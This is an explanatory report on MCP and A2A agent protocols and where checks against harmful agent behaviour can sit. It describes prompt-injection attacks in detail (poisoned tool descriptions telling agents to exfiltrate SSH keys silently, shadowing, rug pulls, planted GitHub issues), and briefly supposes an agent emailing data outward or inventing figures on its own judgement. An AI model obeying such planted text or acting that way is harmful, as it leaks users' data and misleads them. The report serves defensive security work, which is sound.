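# Placing alignment checks inside agent communication and tool-calling protocols

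## How agents call tools, talk to each other, and where a check can sit

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools or messaging other agents, usually over several steps. The model only produces text, so it relies on surrounding software to do things like search a database or send an email. The pieces of that software need a common format for requests and answers, and much of the industry now uses two open standards for this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other and hand over tasks.

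Much of what agents do therefore passes through messages in a known format, and some researchers, companies and standards groups propose to filter, correct or block harmful behaviour there. Others would place the controls where an action takes effect, or train the model to behave well without them. Comparing these proposals requires knowing what information is available at each point where a check could sit.

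*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov et al., 2025) traces MCP and A2A to function calling, which OpenAI introduced in June 2023 so that a model could request a tool in a structured form within OpenAI's own interface. Anthropic generalised the idea across vendors with MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. Much of the appeal was that a shared format reduces the number of integrations developers have to build. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), an industry guide, gives the example of ten AI applications and a hundred tools, which might need 1,000 separate integrations without a shared format. If they share one, each application and each tool needs a single implementation, for a total of 110.

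### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to email the third-quarter report to Dana. The Model Context Protocol specification divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, here the assistant. Clients are connectors inside the host, and each handles one server. A server is an outside program that offers tools or data. This user has one server for the company's document store and one for email.

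Each client first requests a list of tools from its server. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema (a machine-readable specification of the inputs the tool accepts). The host adds these and the user's request to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it answers. The model therefore learns what the email tool does from text the server's developer wrote, and an attacker who controls that text can plant instructions in it.

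The model then proposes a call, naming a tool and its inputs, but the tool has not run yet. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and invoke them based on its own understanding of the situation, although a person should always be able to deny the call. Here the model first proposes fetching the report, reads the result, and then proposes sending the email. If the host's settings require approval, the user sees the recipient and the text and clicks yes.

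The client turns the proposal into an MCP message and sends it to the email server. The server checks the inputs and passes the email to the company's mail provider through the provider's own interface. The email leaves the company at this step, which is outside MCP. The server then returns a result to the client, which passes it to the host, and the host adds it to the model's context. The model tells the user that the email was sent, or proposes another call. The model's only information about whether the email was sent is the server's report.

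### What the message contains

Here is the email call in the format of the specification's revision of 28 July 2026, without the routine web headers:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: send_email
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "req-17",
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "dana@example.com",
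      "subject": "Third-quarter report",
      "body": "Hi Dana, here is the report.",
      "attachment": "q3-report.pdf"
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "office-assistant", "version": "2.1"
      }
    }
  }
}
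```

The lines above the blank line are HTTP headers. `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` repeat two values from the body so that software along the route can read them without opening the body, and servers reject a request whose headers and body don't match, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers' notes on the release candidate. A server running on the user's machine can receive the same body directly from the client, without headers.

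The body follows JSON-RPC 2.0, a convention for writing function calls as structured text, and `jsonrpc` gives the JSON-RPC version. The response must repeat the `id` so that the client can match it to the request. `method` is the kind of operation; `tools/list` would instead have fetched the list of tools. `name` picks the tool, and `arguments` holds the inputs in the format the tool's schema defines.

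`_meta` holds data about the request itself. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires it to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, meaning the optional features the client supports. "Elicitation" here means that the client can put a server's question to the user. A server must reject a call that lacks either entry, so the shortened sample call in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement would fail if a developer copied it. The client's name and version are optional. The protocol doesn't verify them, and the maintainers warn against relying on them for security decisions.

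Before July, a client had to open a session with a handshake and, over HTTP, include the session ID if the server had issued one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both requirements. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. A reviewer would also want to see what the user originally asked for and the model's reasons for proposing the call, but the call has no dedicated field for either.

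If all goes well, the server replies:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": "req-17",
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "Email sent to dana@example.com."}
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

`content` is the material for the model to read. When a tool fails, the server sets `isError` to true and describes the failure in `content`, because otherwise, according to the Model Context Protocol schema, the model could not see the error and correct itself. `resultType` can also be `input_required`, which means the server is sending back a question, such as whether the user really means the Dana at another firm. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. The format therefore already lets a server stop mid-call and consult a person.

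### Handing work to another agent

A2A covers jobs that one agent delegates to another, often one built by a different company. Suppose the company has to send the report out in Japanese and uses a translation firm that has its own agent. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the assistant starts with the agent card, a file that the firm publishes at a fixed web address. The card states who runs the agent, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The assistant then sends the agent a message, which can contain text, raw files, links or structured data.

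For anything beyond a quick reply, the translation agent opens a task with an identifier and a state. The state moves from submitted to working. It can pause at "input required", for example while the agent finds out which of two product names to keep, or at "authorization required". It ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. A completed task produces artifacts, here the Japanese version of the report. The assistant can then email that file through MCP as before.

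MCP and A2A complement each other because MCP standardises how an agent uses a tool, while A2A standardises how it delegates work to other agents. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes a shop in which one agent reads stock levels through MCP and another uses A2A to place orders with the suppliers' agents.

A2A treats the remote agent as opaque. Neither the assistant nor any monitor on the company's side can access that agent's model, memory, plan or tools. A monitor can record the report going out and the translation coming back, but if the translation agent sends the text to a third company in between, the A2A exchange might not show it.

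Neither protocol establishes that both sides understand a message the same way. Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Message Passing*, surveyed 18 agent protocols and found increasingly mature support for transport and message structure, but little for clarifying or verifying meaning. In their example, software can deliver and parse an instruction to book a flight to Springfield without error, even though nobody has established which Springfield is meant.

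### Scale and maintenance

The tracker in *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* counted about 656 million downloads of MCP's Python and TypeScript developer kits in the 30 days to mid-November 2026. Automated build systems download the same package repeatedly, so this number is a poor guide to how many people use MCP. The tracker also counted 64,935 servers in the official registry, up from close to 2,000 a year earlier. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) comes closer to measuring actual use, reporting that millions of people a day use the servers in its Claude assistant's directory, which lists more than 950.

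A2A's adoption is usually measured by how many organisations support it. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports growth from about 50 organisations to over 150 in a year, with Microsoft and Amazon building the protocol into their cloud services. Support is weaker evidence of use than traffic, but some deployments are large. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

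That foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and the project moved to its current foundation on 17 August 2026. A group of Core Maintainers steers MCP, with David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky as lead maintainers, and anyone may propose a change in writing. The maintainers plan a release every six months, with the next two due in March and September 2027, and start planning each one eight months ahead. A new rule is therefore slow to enter the standard, and developers then take more time to adopt it.

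### Four places for a check

A check on the email could sit in the standard that all the software follows, in a gateway between client and server, at the execution boundary where the email leaves, or in the model that proposed sending it.

| Place | Message text | User's intent | Model's reasoning | Real effects | Possible responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Whatever the format carries | Only if a field carries it | Only if a field carries it | No | Require software to reject, change or log a message, or ask a person |
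| Gateway | Yes, in both directions | Only what the messages reveal | No, unless the host forwards it | Only the server's report | Block, rewrite, hold for approval, log |
| Execution boundary | The final action, perhaps not the message | Only as far as a written policy captures it | No | Yes | Block, alter, hold for approval, log |
| Model | Everything the host puts in its context | Yes, in the user's own words | Yes, to some extent | Only the server's report | Decline, reword, ask the user, report a concern |

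The maintainers of a protocol standard can add a field, require clients to refuse certain messages, or define a component that inspects each call, as one proposal would do with an "interceptor", but they cannot make other developers comply. The front page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level. The same page says hosts "must" obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, but the word is in lower case, and under the specification's own conventions only capitalised keywords have their formal force. The standard does have detailed authorisation rules, which settle whether a client may use a server, but a client with permission to send email can still send one it shouldn't. According to the MCP roadmap of August 2026, authorisation also assumes that a person approves access in a browser, while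 more and more callers are agents acting for someone who is absent.

A gateway is a program on the path that inspects, changes, logs or blocks messages. The Agentic AI Foundation hosts one, agentgateway, for routing, policy and record-keeping. A company that sends its agents' traffic through a gateway can keep its rules in one place and hold an email there until a manager approves it. Since the July revision, a gateway can also decide from the headers alone. This is quick but coarse, because the `Mcp-Name` header shows that an email is being sent but not who will receive it. Server developers can mark an input for copying into a header, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers advise against this for personal data, which would normally include an email address. A rule about recipients therefore needs a gateway that reads the body, and the body contains the email but not the conversation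 that led to it.

The execution boundary is the point at which a proposed action takes effect, whatever protocol carried it. When the agent emails the report, that point is the company's outgoing mail system. A rule there covers both emails sent through MCP and emails sent by a script the agent wrote. A check in the mail system can examine the actual recipients and attachment, while a check at a gateway can examine only the request and the server's account of what followed. But the mail system has little context, so an email to Dana looks the same there whether or not anyone asked for it. Some designs partly make up for this with data-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and limits the actions it can influence.

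Only the model has the user's words, the fetched document and its own reasoning together, so it is best placed to notice that there are two people named Dana and ask which one the user means. Developers build this kind of check through training, which makes the model tend to check but doesn't guarantee that it will in the next case. The check also relies on the model's own judgement, so if that judgement is faulty, the check is likely to fail too.

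Leaving the host out of the table is a little artificial, because the host holds the conversation, receives the proposed call and can ask the user a question. Much of what the standard recommends, if implemented at all, is therefore implemented in the host. A host's developer can also build in a gateway-style filter, or restrict what the agent's process can do on the machine.

### Security and alignment

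Proposals for such checks often conflate security problems, in which an outsider subverts the agent, with alignment problems, in which the agent's own aims or judgement are wrong and no outsider is involved.

Suppose the report goes to Dana and also to an address outside the company. If someone hid an instruction in the document the assistant fetched and the model followed it, that is a security failure. If nobody interfered, but the model read that a client was waiting for the figures and thought it would be helpful to copy them in, that is an alignment failure, even if the motive looks benign.

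The two emails can be identical, and a rule against outside recipients stops both. A filter that searches for planted instructions may catch the tampered document, but it has nothing to find when the model acted on its own judgement. If the model sends a summary with invented figures only to Dana, the email passes both the recipient rule and the filter.

The distinction also affects how to read attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of attacks on an agent that achieve the attacker's goal, so it measures security. A gateway that brings this rate close to zero may still do little about an agent that misbehaves without being attacked.

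## Known weaknesses of tool-calling and agent protocols

Most published attacks on agent protocols exploit the fact that a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' results as one sequence of text. The host can label the parts, and developers train models to give some of them less authority, but the model still has to infer from the text which parts to follow. Database software had a similar problem when programs pasted users' input straight into queries. Programmers largely solved it by sending the query and the input separately, but language models have no equivalent separation.

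In prompt injection, an outsider places text where a model will read it, hoping the model will follow it. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through data or tools. MCP gives outsiders more places to put such text and gives the model more ways to act on it, though the problem existed before MCP. Microsoft (2026) notes that injection can bias a summariser's output and can trigger an action when the target is an agent. Its security team also warns that MCP mixes instructions with data, so editing a tool's description can redirect an agent as effectively as editing the developer's own instructions.

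### Poisoned tool descriptions

Tool poisoning is indirect prompt injection in a tool's description. Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for agents, named the attack in April 2025. The company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports two demonstrations on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

For the first, the researchers built a server with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions to read some of the user's private files, pass the contents to the tool through an extra input, and not mention it. One was a configuration file of the kind that often stores credentials for other MCP servers, and another held an SSH key, which can give access to other computers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files and sent them to the server.

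Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog showed a summarised tool name and a simplified view of the inputs. Even the expanded view left out the key, so the user approved an addition without any way of knowing what else was in the call.

The second demonstration used two servers, a trusted one that sent email and the attacker's, which again provided a tool for adding numbers. This time the addition tool's description contained a false rule that the email tool had to send all mail to the attacker's address. The agent followed the rule even when the user named a different recipient. The change was visible in the interaction log only in the inputs of the call itself.

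In an attack that Invariant Labs calls shadowing, a malicious server's tool description changes how the agent uses another server's tool. This works because the host puts every server's descriptions into the same context, so the model can apply one server's instructions to another server's tool. The agent doesn't have to use the attacker's tool, and a single malicious server can expose data that the user entrusted only to trustworthy servers.

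### Descriptions changed after approval

Some clients show the user a tool's description at installation and ask for approval, but the server can return a different description later, a trick known as a rug pull. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined a rug pull with shadowing. The attacker's server first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. On its second launch, it supplied a new description that changed how the agent sent WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted server. The agent then sent the user's chat history to the attacker's number.

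The agent never called the attacker's tool. Sandboxing the malicious server would not have helped, because the attack needed only the tool's description, not the server's code.

The user again had a chance to stop the message, since a confirmation dialog appeared before it was sent. The dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like a short greeting. The chat history was in the same field, but the user would have had to scroll right to see it, and Cursor tended to hide the scrollbar. Someone who checked the number against their contacts might have noticed the problem, but few people know their contacts' numbers by heart.

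Microsoft describes a hypothetical version set in a finance department. A company approves an outside tool that checks suppliers' bank details, and the developer later slips an instruction into the tool's description. The next time an analyst asks about a supplier, the agent gathers 30 unpaid invoices and attaches a summary to its call to the tool. Each step is allowed on its own, because the analyst has permission to read the invoices and the company has approved the server. Microsoft reports seeing the underlying techniques used against enterprise agents in 2026 but names no affected organisation.

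Invariant Labs recommends that clients store a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved description, and compare it before each use. This would catch a changed description but not a change in the code behind it. Pinning a server to one version number may not prevent such code changes. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in tests by the security company Corelight, servers pinned this way still pulled in new versions of other software they depended on.

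### Instructions in tool results

An attack can also work without a malicious server. In a second WhatsApp experiment, Invariant Labs' researchers sent the user a message containing instructions for the agent. When the agent listed recent chats through the trusted server, the result included the message, and the agent followed the instructions and leaked the user's contacts.

Poisoning a tool's results still worked, but it took a little more effort than poisoning its description because the researchers had to adapt the text to the surrounding data. They suggested that this was because training may lead models to give results less authority than descriptions, and because results are less prominent in the model's context.

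Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that instructions planted in a public GitHub post can make an agent leak private data. GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, and anyone can file an "issue" on a public one to report a bug. The researchers set up a demonstration account with a public repository and several private ones, connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server, and filed an issue containing the instructions. When they asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the planted one, fetched material from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository. The leak included the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

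Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each call by default, so the attack works only if the user approves the call without checking it or has switched to "Always Allow". Invariant Labs says many users have switched.

No component malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The server returned a real issue that the user had asked to see, and the agent used access that the user had granted. The researchers concluded that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub could not fix the problem alone. Many useful agents have access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out, a combination that Willison calls a "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*.

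In August 2025, GitHub partly closed one route by adding a scan for leaked secrets, such as access tokens, to tool calls that involve public repositories. GitHub (2025) acknowledges that public content can contain instructions that trick agents into pasting credentials. But the scan targets credentials, so it would probably not have blocked the salary.

### Shared names and messages from other agents

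Two servers can give their tools the same name. If the host lists both tools without showing which server each belongs to, the model may pick the wrong one. A user or an agent can also mistakenly install an impostor server with a familiar name. Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a security researcher's blog post, cites a paper from a university in Huazhong that lists both tool-name conflicts and server-name collisions among the threats to MCP. A host can resolve tool-name conflicts by putting the server's name in front of the tool's. Impersonation is harder to prevent because someone has to know which server is genuine.

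Injected text can also travel between agents. Suppose the translation firm's agent works on a document containing a planted instruction. It may carry the instruction over into the translation, or follow it and send the office assistant a misleading request. Either way, its message enters the assistant's context much as a tool result would. The company can't inspect what the other agent read, because A2A treats that agent as opaque. Authentication establishes which firm sent the message, but not where the words in it came from. Invariant Labs' demonstrations all used MCP with a single agent, so this argument is based on how A2A works rather than on those tests.

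### The email to Dana, under attack

Suppose the office assistant's user adds a third server, which looks up public holidays. Its tool description contains a false rule about where email must be sent, either from the start or after a later change. The user again asks the assistant to send the third-quarter report to Dana.

The assistant fetches the report from the document store as before. It then proposes a call to the email tool with an outsider's address in the `to` field. The tool, subject, text and attachment are the same as in the legitimate call. The inputs pass the email server's schema check, so the server sends the report and returns the address it used. The model, still following the planted text, tells the user that the report has gone to Dana. The assistant never calls the holiday tool, so that tool's server supplies only its list of tools.

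The user knows that the report was for Dana but may see only a summary of the call. Neither a gateway nor the company's mail system has the user's request, so neither can check the recipient against it. A gateway may have handled the holiday server's description, but earlier and on a different connection. The model has the request, the planted rule and the recipient, but in this case it has already followed the rule. Later sections test each placement against this attack.

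### How seven clients handled poisoned tools

The demonstrations on Cursor do not show how other applications would have behaved. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared several applications directly. The researchers first listed 57 threats to MCP systems and scored each out of 50 on criteria such as damage and ease of exploitation. Tool poisoning scored 46.5, a rug pull 34.5 and shadowing 21. The researchers acknowledge that the scores are subjective, and the low score for shadowing is hard to reconcile with demonstrations in which it redirected both email and WhatsApp messages.

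In November 2025, the researchers connected seven MCP clients (in this report's terms, mostly hosts with clients inside them) to a malicious server on a local machine and made harmless requests, such as adding two numbers. They used four poisoned tools. The first was designed to get private files read and passed on, and the second to get priority over other tools so that it could log the user's activity. The third was designed to put a deceptive link in the answer, and the fourth to make the agent download and run a script.

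"Safe" in the table means that the attack failed, "partial" that it ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" that it succeeded undetected.

| Client | Model listed | Private files | Activity log | Deceptive link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
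| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Of the 28 results, 16 were safe, seven were partial and five were unsafe. Four of the five unsafe results were in Cursor. No client was safe against all four attacks. The paper's conclusion reports a 0% attack success rate for Claude Desktop, which is correct only if its partial result counts as a defence.

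Some of the safe results are weak evidence of the client's own defences. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, where the disguised link could not appear. Huang and colleagues credit the model for the refusals in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue during the file test. Five of the seven clients did not check tool descriptions, and the other two checked them only partly. Claude Desktop and Cline included all the inputs in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones, the same weakness that Invariant Labs had exploited seven months earlier.

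The researchers argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, saying they used the same model everywhere except in Gemini CLI. But their list of tested software shows that Cursor ran with several models, Cline with two and Langflow with an older Claude model, so Cursor's failures could come from the editor, the models or both. Claude Desktop and Claude Code are easier to compare because both ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. They differed on two of the four attacks, with each doing better on one. The client therefore seems to make some difference, though the table gives only one verdict for each client and attack, and a model's behaviour can vary between runs. The software versions are also a year old.

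### Incidents outside the laboratory

Everything described so far took place in tests or constructed scenarios, apart from Microsoft's unnamed cases. In most of the best-documented real incidents, by contrast, the attacker did not need to deceive the model.

In September 2025 an attacker published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The attacker took the name and most of the code from a genuine project by Postmark, an email delivery service. According to Postmark, they built trust over 15 versions, then released version 1.0.16, which secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. Koi, the security company that discovered this, found that a single added line of code put an extra address in the blind-copy field.

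The result resembles the attack on the email to Dana, but here the server added the extra recipient after the model had proposed a legitimate call and the client had sent a legitimate message. A gateway between client and server would therefore have found nothing unusual. The company's mail logs could show the extra recipient, and both Postmark and Koi advise users to check them.

Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, and from that estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi's account suggests that developers had long trusted the tool, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The attacker later deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept working.

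More impostors followed in 2026. The security firm Straiker described attackers who copied an MCP server for the Oura health-tracking ring, invented GitHub accounts to pose as its contributors and got a version carrying malware listed in public registries. Island traced a much larger operation to roughly 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. The operation's latest wave included fake MCP servers and fake "skills", which are packages that extend what an agent can do. When Island tested Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT, all three brought up malicious repositories without being given a link. An agent that looks for its own tools can therefore choose a malicious one, as a careless developer might.

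The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes a case from late 2026, analyzed by the security company Apiiro, in which two servers posed as helpers for cryptocurrency exchanges. They launched malware as soon as an agent started them on a Windows computer, so a prompt asking the user to approve a tool call would have come too late. The malware replaced copied payment addresses with the attackers' own, which had received about $49,900. Apiiro did not publish the number of victims, and some of the money may have come from other sources.

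There is less evidence of real-world prompt injection. The security company Wiz set up decoy servers and recorded live attacks on MCP servers and on LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to language models. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) lists prompt injection among them, alongside credential theft and the hijacking of computers to mine cryptocurrency. Decoys show that attackers are trying, but not how often they succeed against real users. The shortage of named victims offers little reassurance, because the log of a successful injection can show an approved agent making approved calls.

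### What a patch can fix

Some of the flaws found in MCP software are ordinary bugs. *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described one in the official Python developer kit that let a malicious server redirect the login process and steal credentials. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fixed it. Another was in an MCP server that the German web host Mittwald offered so that customers' AI assistants could manage their accounts. According to *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026), an attacker used the flaw to read customers' session tokens, which can stand in for a password, and compromised 56 customer projects.

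Bugs like these are coding errors in particular programs. Hasan and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, studied 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%. A patch can fix a general vulnerability if someone writes it and users install it. That doesn't always happen. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install abandoned servers that appeared in their training data and have serious flaws nobody is fixing.

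In tool poisoning, a host can follow the MCP specification exactly and still pass a poisoned description to the model. Huang and colleagues point out that the specification does not require clients to validate the descriptions they receive. A compliant host can also pass on shadowing attacks and instructions in tool results, because they are valid text under the protocol.

Stricter clients could fix some of these weaknesses. They could display every input in full and ask for approval again when a tool's description changes. They could also keep one server's descriptions from affecting another server's tools, although this is difficult while one model reads all the descriptions.

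It is much harder to decide whether a sentence in a tool result is information or an order, because the answer depends on what the user wants. An email might contain a request to forward an invoice to the accounts department. If the user wanted a summary of the inbox, the assistant should report the request without acting on it. If the user asked the assistant to deal with the inbox, forwarding the invoice may be right.

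## The case for writing checks into the protocol standard

The main argument for putting checks into the standard is that if a host can follow the MCP specification exactly and still pass a poisoned tool description to its model, fixing that host leaves every other compliant host exposed. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) call such weaknesses architectural and want the protocol itself to change. They argue that patching a database bug in one server won't stop another server from overstating what it is allowed to do, or keep one server's output from steering another server's tools.

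*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that clients have no built-in way to check that a tool is still the one the user approved. It recommends signed tool definitions, stored hashes and a permanent log of changes.

Supporters also want to avoid duplicated work. Many companies already filter their agents' traffic, but a filter written for one gateway or host rarely works in another. The *Interceptors Charter* of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls this an "M × N integration problem", the same kind of problem that made a shared protocol attractive. In the abstract for their talk at MCP Dev Summit North America (2026), two Bloomberg employees argue that MCP solved the problem for data but moved it to the filters. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where MCP defences sit, found that researchers usually propose them in isolation and that coverage is uneven. With one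 standard hook, a company could write a filter once and use it across gateways and hosts.

The main proposals would either sign tool definitions and messages, to show where they came from, or give filters a standard place to run.

### Signed tool definitions

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this text. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, apply this to tools in four steps:

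1. The tool's provider writes a definition with the name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions, and signs all of it.
2. The client checks the signature before it shows the tool to the user or the model. If the signature is missing or wrong, the client can hide the tool, show a warning or block it.
3. The user approves the tool, and the client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
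4. When the client next receives the definition, it compares the two. A new version triggers another approval request, and so does changed content under the old version number.

This adds proof of authorship to the stored fingerprint that Invariant Labs recommended. It would have stopped the WhatsApp rug pull if the user had then refused the new description.

Bhatt and colleagues say their design also counters tool poisoning, but they use the term mainly for a fake tool that poses as a trusted one. Signatures work well against an impostor, who doesn't have the real provider's key. They do much less against tool poisoning as Invariant Labs used the term, where a developer plants instructions in the description of their own tool.

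Changes to a tool's code are also hard to catch. In one of Bhatt and colleagues' examples, a wallpaper tool starts uploading the user's financial documents while its name and version stay the same. They propose including a hash of the tool's interface contract in the signed definition, so that changing the contract requires a new version. But a developer could add the upload without changing the contract, and the signed definition would stay the same.

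Bhatt and colleagues therefore add a policy engine, a program that checks each call against written rules about who may do what to which resource. It could deny the wallpaper tool access to documents, but only if the tool's file access goes through the engine. The researchers acknowledge that someone would have to certify or audit the software to guarantee this. They built a prototype but report no tests against attacks.

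### Signed messages

Sharif (2026), in *MCPS*, proposes signing every message as well as every tool definition. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. For the call that emails the report to Dana, the process would be:

1. The client converts the message to a fixed layout, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and computes its hash.
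2. It combines the hash with the time, a random number that it uses only once, and the identifier of its "passport", a credential that ties its key to an identity and a web address.
3. It signs the combination and attaches the result to the message in a new `mcps` field. Software that doesn't support the extension ignores the field.
4. The email server rejects the message if it is too old (five minutes by default, plus a minute for clock differences), if the random number has appeared before, or if the passport has expired or belongs to a different address. It then recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

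These checks would block a call if someone changed its recipient in transit or sent an old call again. Encryption already protects messages in transit on most web connections, but that protection ends when the message arrives. A signature stays with the message, so investigators can later show which agent sent it.

For tools, Sharif has the client store the hash of each signed definition. If a definition changes, the client's response depends on a trust level from 0 to 4. By default, the client warns the user at levels 1 and 2 and rejects the tool at levels 3 and 4. Level 3 requires signed tool definitions and proof that the provider controls its web address. Level 4 adds a security audit and a live check for withdrawn credentials.

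The draft, dated 21 August 2026, doesn't fit the current protocol because it relies on MCP's opening handshake, which the 28 July revision removed. Clients and servers in the draft use the handshake to agree on security settings, and they sign a record of it so that an attacker can't remove the security extension unnoticed. Both steps would need redesigning to work with self-contained requests.

### What a signature proves

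A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these exact words, but not that the words are true or harmless. Sharif states that a malicious operator can validly sign a poisoned tool definition, and that software should not treat the signature as evidence of safety. The same limit applies to code. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) write in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* that a signature shows who published a program but not what it does once it runs.

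The benefit of signing depends on whose signatures a client accepts. The attacker who copied the postmark-mcp server could have signed the copy with their own key, so a client that accepted any valid signature would have let it in. Requiring Postmark's own signature would have kept the copy out.

A company can enforce such a list without waiting for the standard. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a product, enclawed, that already does so in production, using signed clearances for servers and a list of allowed tools for each. Its developers have not yet built a way to withdraw a clearance or submitted the design as an extension to MCP. Until they do, other clients have little reason to recognise its clearances, and a standard could reduce this kind of fragmentation.

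### Interceptors

Signatures don't help a client judge a message's content. SEP-1763, a formal proposal to extend MCP, would give programs that judge content a standard form, called an interceptor. The proposal was published in November 2025, and a revised version replaced it in April 2026.

An interceptor is either a validator, which reads a message and returns a decision such as accept or block, or a mutator, which returns a changed message. Degiorgio and Chan (2026), in *Interceptors for MCP*, give the example of a message that contains a social security number. A validator would block the message, while a mutator would redact the number. They also describe a validator at Bloomberg that checks whether the sources an agent cites exist and notifies the agent if they don't.

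Each interceptor registers for certain events and for the request phase, the response phase or both. In the email example, a validator on `tools/call` requests could check the recipient before the request reached the email server, and one on `tools/call` responses could check the server's report. A validator on `tools/list` responses could check the tool descriptions before they reached the model.

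Data leaving a trusted area goes through the mutators and then the validators, so the validators check the version that will be sent. Data entering it goes through the validators first. Validators run in parallel because they don't change anything, while mutators run one after another.

An interceptor can run in enforce mode or audit mode. In audit mode, a validator only logs its decision, and a mutator works out its change without applying it. A company could use audit mode to find out how much legitimate work a new rule would block before enforcing it. Audit mode replaced a third type of interceptor in the original proposal that was only for observation.

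If an interceptor crashes, a setting called `failOpen` determines whether the message continues without the check. Letting messages through keeps the agents working, but an attacker who can crash the interceptor can get past it. Blocking messages is safer, but it halts the agents whenever the interceptor is down.

### Where the interceptor proposal stands

Interceptors are not part of the MCP standard. The working group received its charter on 21 April 2026, with three leads from Bloomberg and one from Saxo Bank. According to MCP Hangar's *ADR-005* (2026), a design note from a project that builds such filters, the original proposal closed on 22 April and its successor was still open on 1 May. In late November, MCP's index of accepted and final proposals included none on interceptors, and its page for the working group still listed an accepted proposal as a goal.

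Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* classifies the work as experimental, so any part of it can change at any time. To reach the next stage, beta, the group needs an accepted proposal and a working implementation in an official developer kit. To become a stable extension, it needs a second accepted proposal, two independent implementations that work together, and a conformance test. Even a stable extension is off by default, and developer kits don't have to support it, unless it is promoted into the core specification.

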